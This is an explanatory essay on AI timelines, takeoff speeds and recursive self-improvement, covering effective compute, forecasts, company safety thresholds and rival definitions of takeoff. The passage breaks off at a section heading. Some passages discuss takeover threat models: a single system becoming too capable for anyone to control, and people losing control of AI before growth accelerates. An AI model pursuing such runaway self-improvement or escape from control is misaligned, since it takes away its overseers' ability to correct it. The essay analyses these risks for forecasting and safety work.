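# AI timelines, AI takeoff and recursive self-improvement: what the terms mean, and why fast benchmark progress is not the same thing

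## What drives AI progress, and the two questions about its pace

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Takeoff is the transition that begins when AI systems start to drive their own further improvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Both depend on how fast AI systems improve, which depends on what goes into building them.

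### How a new model comes about

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains a model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and making small adjustments to those numbers until the outputs improve. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, and people in the field use the word "compute" for both the calculation and the chips that perform it.

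The final training run of an AI model comes at the end of a longer process. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a new way of wiring the network or a stricter filter on the training text. The team compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it, and tries again at larger sizes if the change seems to help. Changes that keep helping go into the recipe for the next full-size run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs behind released models took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other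 research. These are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of the actual arithmetic may well be smaller, since chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

AI developers use compute both to find better methods (experiment compute) and to apply them when training models (training compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of AI progress on this division. In its account, research labour and experiment compute produce better methods. The accumulated methods, along with training compute and data, determine how capable the next model is. By the estimates the paper collects, staff numbers at the leading companies rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though outsiders have few good figures for models after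 2024.

AI itself has recently become an input to AI progress, because models now write code for the people building their successors. Running these models also uses compute, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding of this kind had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues draw this feedback as an arrow from the capability of today's models back to the research that improves the next ones. Much of the argument about takeoff is over how strong this feedback is.

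### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

There is no good unit for counting ideas, so researchers measure how much training compute better methods save. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a company needed 900 units of compute to train a model to a certain capability last year and needs 300 this year, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

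Multiply algorithmic efficiency (*A*) by training compute (*T*) and you have effective compute:

effective compute = *A* × *T*

Suppose a company uses twice as much training compute as last year, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then six times last year's, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on six times last year's compute. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and on a logarithmic scale the better methods account for about 60% of the sixfold rise.

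Estimates of how fast *A* grows differ a lot. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to data on past systems and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or roughly 2.7-fold growth in *A* a year. A cruder check uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching its skill at predicting text took about 700 times less training by 2026, or around 2.5-fold less each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold growth a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That interval is so wide that the rate is close to unknown. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and the public data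 on the later stages of training are too thin to show a trend.

Researchers usually estimate *A* as the rise in capability that extra training compute does not explain, so it includes the effect of anything else that improved, such as data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, and gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute.

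The value of a new method can also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In an example Epoch AI takes from their results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So *A* depends on scale, and some of its past growth happened only because companies kept scaling up. This weakens the case that better ideas alone could carry progress forward on a fixed stock of chips. However, these experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying the results to the largest models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

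### Benchmarks and saturation

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. People mostly use benchmarks to find out what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers or a collection of software bugs to fix. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare scores from different models and years.

A benchmark can't show much further improvement once models score close to its maximum. If each year's best model scores 12, then 45, 88, 97 and 98 on a test of 100 questions, the newest model may have improved on its predecessor as much as any earlier one did, but the test has too few hard questions left to show it. Such a benchmark is called saturated. Somebody then writes a harder test, and scores start again near the bottom. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks saturate too quickly to capture long-run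 trends, which is another reason the estimates of algorithmic efficiency are so imprecise.

Researchers have built scales that cover a wider range of capability, including an index that merges many benchmarks and a measure of how long a task a model can complete. On the merged index, capability has risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute multiplied by a given factor. These scales measure how good a model is, but not whether people or AI systems did the research behind it. Two models can earn the same score when one came from a larger budget and the other from AI systems inventing better methods.

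### One question about a date, two about pace

Someone who asks how fast AI is moving may want to know any of three things. The first is when AI systems will reach some milestone, such as doing the work of a typical office employee. An AI timeline answers that. The other two are about pace. The question about takeoff is how the transition will go once AI systems drive their own improvement, and the other is how fast benchmark scores are rising now. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, similarly uses "timelines" for when transformative AI arrives and "takeoff speed" for whether its abilities and effects then grow gradually over years or explosively over days or weeks.

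Using benchmark scores to answer every question about the pace of AI progress can be badly misleading, even though they are the only part of that progress anyone can measure today. Two hypothetical histories show why. In both, capability tracks effective compute, and the milestone of interest requires a million times the effective compute of year zero.

In the human-run history, people do all the research for ten years, with generous funding from investors. Training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and benchmarks saturate almost as fast as people can write them. The models reach the milestone in the sixth year. By the end of the tenth, effective compute is about 62 billion times its starting level. Still, no AI system has contributed anything to its successor, and there has been no takeoff. If the money ran out,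 training compute would stop growing at once. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because a fixed number of researchers with a fixed number of chips would run out of easy problems and face harder ones.

In the handover history, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, so effective compute grows fourfold a year. On a scale where multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, scores rise a little over half as fast as in the human-run history. After eight years, effective compute has grown about 65,000-fold, and AI systems are good enough to take over the research, so the company hands it to them. With no new chips, they triple algorithmic efficiency in six months, again in the next three months, and again in the following six weeks. Less than eleven months after the handover, effective compute has grown 27-fold, and the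 models have passed the milestone during the last tripling.

An observer comparing the two worlds' scores in year seven would have picked the wrong one as more likely to have a takeoff. The milestone also arrives about three years sooner in the world that never has one. Real events may fall between the two, with AI systems taking over research piece by piece while people still do much of the work. In that case, AI accounts for only part of how fast scores rise, and someone has to work out how large that part is.

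### Forecasts and safety thresholds

A forecaster in year seven of the handover history who extended the trend in scores would expect the milestone at the end of year ten, more than a year too late, and would make a larger error for anything beyond it. The cause of a given pace matters as much as the pace. Progress that comes from spending is limited by chip production, electricity and investors' patience, all of which a forecaster can study. Progress that comes from AI doing the research might accelerate itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers this possibility using *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Cotra's interpretation is that capabilities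 at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra argues that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, a conclusion that would not follow if the doubling had come from buying more chips.

In 2025, METR asked forecasters directly about the pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Neither estimate is a timeline, because each could be right whether a particular milestone arrives in 2028 or 2040.

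Companies face the same problem when they decide what should trigger stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Models can reach it by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect capability gains at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The human-run history would not meet this last condition, however fast its scores rose.

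Anthropic explains the doubling of the rate of progress in terms of effective compute. If compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, as much as it would in three ordinary years. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant this, and not a doubling of researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress.

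OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and Critical also calls for safeguards during development. For self-improvement, the Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026. The post mainly objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold is met. The handover history lends this objection some support. The first tripling runs at about 1.6 times the old pace of fourfold a year, the second at about 3.2 times and the third at about 6.3 times, so a fivefold pace appears only nine months after the handover. That pace would then have to last several months to meet the threshold, but the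 models pass the milestone within weeks.

The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when models can complete tasks that take a person two months. Outsiders could check that more easily, but it is a limit on ability, so models would reach it in the human-run history too. There is a case for such a limit, since a very capable model may be dangerous however it was developed, but its purpose differs from that of a rule meant to detect runaway AI research. OpenAI's numbers may change anyway, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

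Applying any of these rules requires telling ordinary AI development apart from recursive self-improvement when both are happening at the same company. Jackson addresses this difficulty in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Informed people can disagree about the same company. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgement that the models it had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

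## AI timelines: when a named milestone will be reached

Forecasters usually state an AI timeline as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by each year. Eli Lifland gave a typical one in December 2025 in the *AI Futures Model*, a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Lifland estimated a 10% chance that an AI able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

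The long gap between the last two dates is normal. Most timelines have a long tail on the late side, because a milestone can be delayed for decades but can't arrive in the past. The most likely single year therefore comes before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. People easily confuse the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might overtake human researchers in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

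A claim like "AGI by 2030" gives no probability and usually doesn't define the milestone. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, but forecasters define it very differently. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and of the previous ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, this one comes with no definition, so it is hard to see how anyone could grade it.

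### What the main definitions test

Some milestones concern how well AI performs tasks. The best-known survey question of this type is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. "Every task" includes physical work, so a single trade that is hard to automate could delay HLMI by years.

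Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with a five-level scale. The lowest level, "Emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. The next three correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest, "Superhuman", is better than everyone. A system gets one rating for a narrow skill and another for generality. To count as a "Competent" AGI, it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some. The scale leaves out physical work, cost and deployment, and the paper does not specify the list of tasks.

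Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, needed criteria that somebody could check. Its main AGI question requires one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as the AI, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on a broad exam and solve interview-style programming problems. A panel could check all four in a few days, but most jobs involve other tasks.

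Other milestones are about replacing workers. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", again in the sense of feasibility. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is looser because it covers only most work. The charter does not mention cost or specify whether physical labour counts, though a large share of the world's paid work is physical. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, distinguishes between AI being capable enough to perform a task and being able to automate it across the economy, which neither of the other definitions does. Automation also requires enough chips to run a copy for every person now doing the task. In addition, organisations must be able to make the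 switch profitably within a year if they make it a priority.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it might completely fail to meet these goals. The company described the intern as a system that meaningfully speeds up its researchers, and the later system as one that can carry out larger research projects by itself. The September date has now passed. Whether OpenAI met the target depends on how large a speed-up counts as meaningful, and the announcement gave no number. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding would be consistent with having such an intern, but that figure measures how much the company uses its models, not how good they are at research. The 2028 target is more demanding,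 but it also lacks a measurable threshold.

Some forecasters ask when AI will actually replace researchers, since a system capable of doing so may work alongside them for a while first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things people may mean by a timeline. One is the time until AI has taken over AI R&D and people are functionally out of the loop. Another is the time until an AI with particular capabilities exists, which could come before people are out of the loop if a company kept them in charge out of caution or habit.

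The last group of milestones is about economic effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 report defined it more precisely as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% to 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. These definitions do not specify what the AI can do, so a collection of narrow systems might qualify. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could also delay growth long after capabilities have taken off, a drawback Davidson raises about any measure based on GDP.

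### How wording moves dates

The survey by Grace and colleagues remains the clearest demonstration of how much a question's wording affects forecasts, though its own forecasts are now dated. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For full automation of labour, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116.

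The two dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about labour came after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those jobs may have made people more cautious. Some people may also have been thinking about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

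The form of the question affected the answers even when the milestone stayed the same. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. A 50% chance of HLMI came out 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to these two quite different answers, so I would not read much into its exact value.

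Newer surveys define their milestones more tightly, but the dates still depend heavily on the milestone chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the date by which experts give a 50% chance of AGI moves to around the late 2050s.

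In the same weeks, the same panel forecast a milestone on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, about twenty years before the same people expected AGI. Quoting only the AGI forecast or only the time-horizon forecast as "what experts think about AI timelines" would be badly misleading.

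Economic milestones seem even further away. Tetlock (2026) and coauthors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and elsewhere surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the roughly 2% that government and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. A respondent could expect some form of AGI by 2030 and still think that transformative AI, with growth ten times as fast, was decades away.

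### The AI Futures Model and its dates

The AI Futures Project derives dates from measured trends rather than from surveys of opinion, and each author can then adjust the result. Its model simulates AI development in three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. In the original version, the authors extended METR's time horizon trend to the task length at which they guessed this would happen, and worked out the effective compute required. In the simulation, effective compute grows faster as AI helps with research, and slower if the supply of chips, money or researchers runs short.
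2. **Automating research taste.** Taste means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder implements experiments quickly, but somebody still has to decide which ones deserve the limited compute. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI R&D.
3. **AI improving AI.** With people out of the process, the model tracks progress to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to artificial superintelligence. A superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

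The paper also uses the interval from Automated Coder to superintelligence as a measure of takeoff. It acknowledges that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses and that its extrapolation from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

The definition of the first milestone has also changed. In December 2025, an Automated Coder was an AI that could replace the entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. An AI could meet the second definition but not the first if a company found it more valuable than its engineers, but the engineers still did a tenth of the work that no AI could manage. The authors may well mean the same thing by both definitions, but applying them strictly could give different dates.

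In August 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite number would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date, from company revenue and from coding uplift, and the three gave similar answers. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which gives

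months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. The logarithm of 19 to base 2 is about 4.2, so the milestone is about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months. Using that figure instead moves the date to about November 2027. A month and a half of disagreement over a quantity that people mostly estimate by asking engineers how productive they feel is worth half a year on the forecast.

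Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. Its replacement in December 2025 gave 2032, mostly because it modelled the automation of research differently. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Part of the shift came from new AI models extending the fast trend in time horizons, and part came from Kokotajlo lowering the horizon he assumed would match the milestone, from three years of human work to one.

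In the latest forecasts, dated November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2028. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. All these dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows development. The group explicitly adopted that assumption only in August and had been unclear about it before, so its older medians are not strictly comparable.

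Other people who took the METR report seriously have not gone as far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from that milestone to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will be delayed by the need for data that only those fields can supply. METR studied AI research inside one company, so its findings cannot settle whether they are right. I think Tadepalli's objection is correct, and that it makes the forecast for TED-AI considerably less certain than the one for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

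### A model that proves famous theorems

Events in late 2026 were hard to fit to the definitions. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That would be around 2050, slightly after HLMI. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came in November 2026, three years after the survey. That same month, Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work.

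The table applies the definitions to a hypothetical model that can prove famous theorems but does not meet a research employer's standard.

| Milestone | Does the model reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a famous open problem | Yes | One success is enough |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | It must do every task better than people, including wiring a house |
| *Levels of AGI* | Near the top for mathematics, lower for generality | The general rating depends on most cognitive tasks |
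| OpenAI's AGI | Probably not | Proving theorems is a tiny part of economically valuable work |
| Metaculus's AGI | No, unless it can control a robot | It must assemble the model car |
| Automated Coder | Unknown | Only coding counts |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Very probably not | It must match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Transformative AI | No | A proof does not speed up economic growth |

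The answers differ because some definitions depend on a system's best skill, some on its typical skill and some on its worst. A person's skills tend to be at similar levels, so an employer would assume that somebody who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could write a decent research memo. That assumption is less safe for an AI system, because its skills are much more uneven.

Progress is uneven partly because some tasks are easier to check than others. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. A milestone such as "AI can do a month of work" could therefore arrive years earlier for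 some kinds of work than for others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check because a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whereas there is no comparable way to judge whether a research question was worth asking.

### Are milestones too vague to forecast?

A forecast of "AGI 2027" can't be tested unless it defines AGI. If the term can mean a dozen things, the forecaster can always claim afterwards to have meant one that came true, and a forecast that can't fail carries no information. A sceptic could conclude that forecasting AGI is hopeless. Even careful groups can be inconsistent about the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional in the body of its post, but a footnote to the same post describes AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of tasks.

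The usual reply is to write questions specific enough to score, because nobody can score forecasts about an undefined AGI. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defends this approach, arguing that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when any one of them is unlikely, although vague claims are more likely to be true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

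Even when a question is clearly scorable, the thing it measures may stop mattering before the date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. This showed that forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress on the benchmark, but the question was no longer much use as a guide to 2030.

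Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had a similar difficulty with a January 2026 prediction that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative. But METR's tasks were nearly saturated by then, and the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes both almost no progress since the previous best model and a horizon already above the year-end forecast.

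The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves by a vote of the panel, which keeps it close to what people care about and still produces an answer, though the panel's standards may rise as AI improves. Asking about several milestones at once also helps, since a forecaster who gives dates for eight-hour software tasks, a commercial AGI and GDP growth has to be consistent across them. I think the vagueness objection applies to most public claims about AGI but not to the better forecasts, which state the milestone, the probability and the conditions, though they can still be wrong about whether the milestone matters.

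### What a date leaves out

As with the human-run and handover histories, the date of a milestone does not show what caused the progress towards it. For example, one of the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues is a simple extrapolation that assumes automation causes no further acceleration beyond the recent pace. It puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Another forecast uses their full model, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and keeps only the simulations that matched their reading of METR's estimate for November. The median date in those simulations is February 2027.

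The two calculations give dates only five to seven months apart, in the same calendar year, though only one includes a feedback loop that grows stronger along the way. If the milestone arrived in the summer of 2027, nobody could tell from the date alone which calculation had described the world better. Nobody could tell from the milestone's name either, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a system that could do all AI research from then on, and people might have done nearly all the research that produced it.

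## AI takeoff: where it starts, where it ends and how it is timed

A timeline gives the date of one milestone, whereas takeoff is a period of time. To call it fast or slow, people need a starting point, an end point and a way to measure the time between them, and they choose all three differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues the definitions in use. Its author wrote it because people kept giving unexpected answers when asked what they meant by a "fast" or "slow" takeoff.

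### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff starts with a system of roughly human-level intelligence and ends with strong superintelligence, which is vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. Bostrom uses an ordinary clock. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between two of the labels.)

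The labels reflect how much time people would have to respond. If takeoff lasted decades, governments could pass laws and engineers could test each generation of systems before building the next, but if it lasted a few days, almost nobody outside the project would have time to act.

Measuring takeoff from "human level" is difficult because AI systems' skills are so uneven that there may be no particular moment when one reaches it. The researcher Tobias Baumann made this objection and proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises instead. Baumann also suggested measuring takeoff in economic time, which runs faster when the economy grows faster, or political time, which runs faster when society changes faster. Some safety researchers would rather compare the length of takeoff with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer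 to what they care about but much harder to measure.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

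Bostrom times takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. Davidson thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period before that, when AI is already hugely useful. Davidson expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, because human-level AI would increase the research effort on better methods more than tenfold.

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff from how much more effective compute is needed to get from its start to its end, and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess is that 10,000 times as much is needed. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, with people making all the investments and AI never helping, takeoff would last eight years. A more detailed model with more bottlenecks gives twelve years, or five if AI also contributes to research and economic growth. When Davidson ran the model on many plausible combinations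 of inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

These inputs date from 2023, when Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, so the exact lengths deserve little weight now. The drop from twelve years to five is more useful because it isolates the effect of AI's own contribution to progress.

Davidson also timed takeoff using only the tasks in AI software and hardware research. The median rose to 4.3 years in the same simulations. AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI reaches 20% of its tasks sooner and timing starts earlier. A takeoff can therefore be longer just because it is measured from an earlier starting point.

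### One project or many

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what would take off. In Yudkowsky's version, called "hard takeoff" or "foom", a single system quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Takeoff starts roughly when that system begins to pull ahead of the rest of the world and ends when nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, though he later said it was not strictly necessary.

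Hanson expected many projects to advance together, with none far enough ahead to outdo everyone else. In his debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he begins with companies that make tools. Tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop, and a set of tools may improve together very quickly for a while. Hanson observes that these bursts usually end soon.

Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, as the latest in a series of ever faster modes of growth. Some people call this view "slow takeoff", even though Hanson did not expect slow change. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would account for most of that growth.

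### Doubling world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining takeoff by the growth of world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling is complete. World output now grows around 3% a year, and it would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the case where output never doubles within a single year.

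The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff, because output would usually also double over a four-year period that included most of that year.

Some historical evidence supports expecting a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for doublings of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are extremely rough, but every later acceleration, including the industrial revolution, was gradual by this standard.

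A small calculation shows how quickly AI would have to spread through the economy to break the pattern. Suppose AI can do any work that people do. Let human output stay fixed at 1, let AI output be *a*, and let *a* grow by a factor of *g* each year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1 / (*g* − 2)

If AI output triples every year, AI already produces as much as people do when the explosive year begins (*a* = 1). Total output has roughly doubled in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output has risen by only an eighth when the explosive year begins (*a* = 1/8), so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is close to tripling. This is only a rough guide, because in reality some tasks would need people for longer, which would hold total output back.

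World output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it might not reflect the transition at all. In a 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Even in less drastic scenarios, people could lose control of AI well before economic growth accelerates.

### Starting the clock at self-improvement

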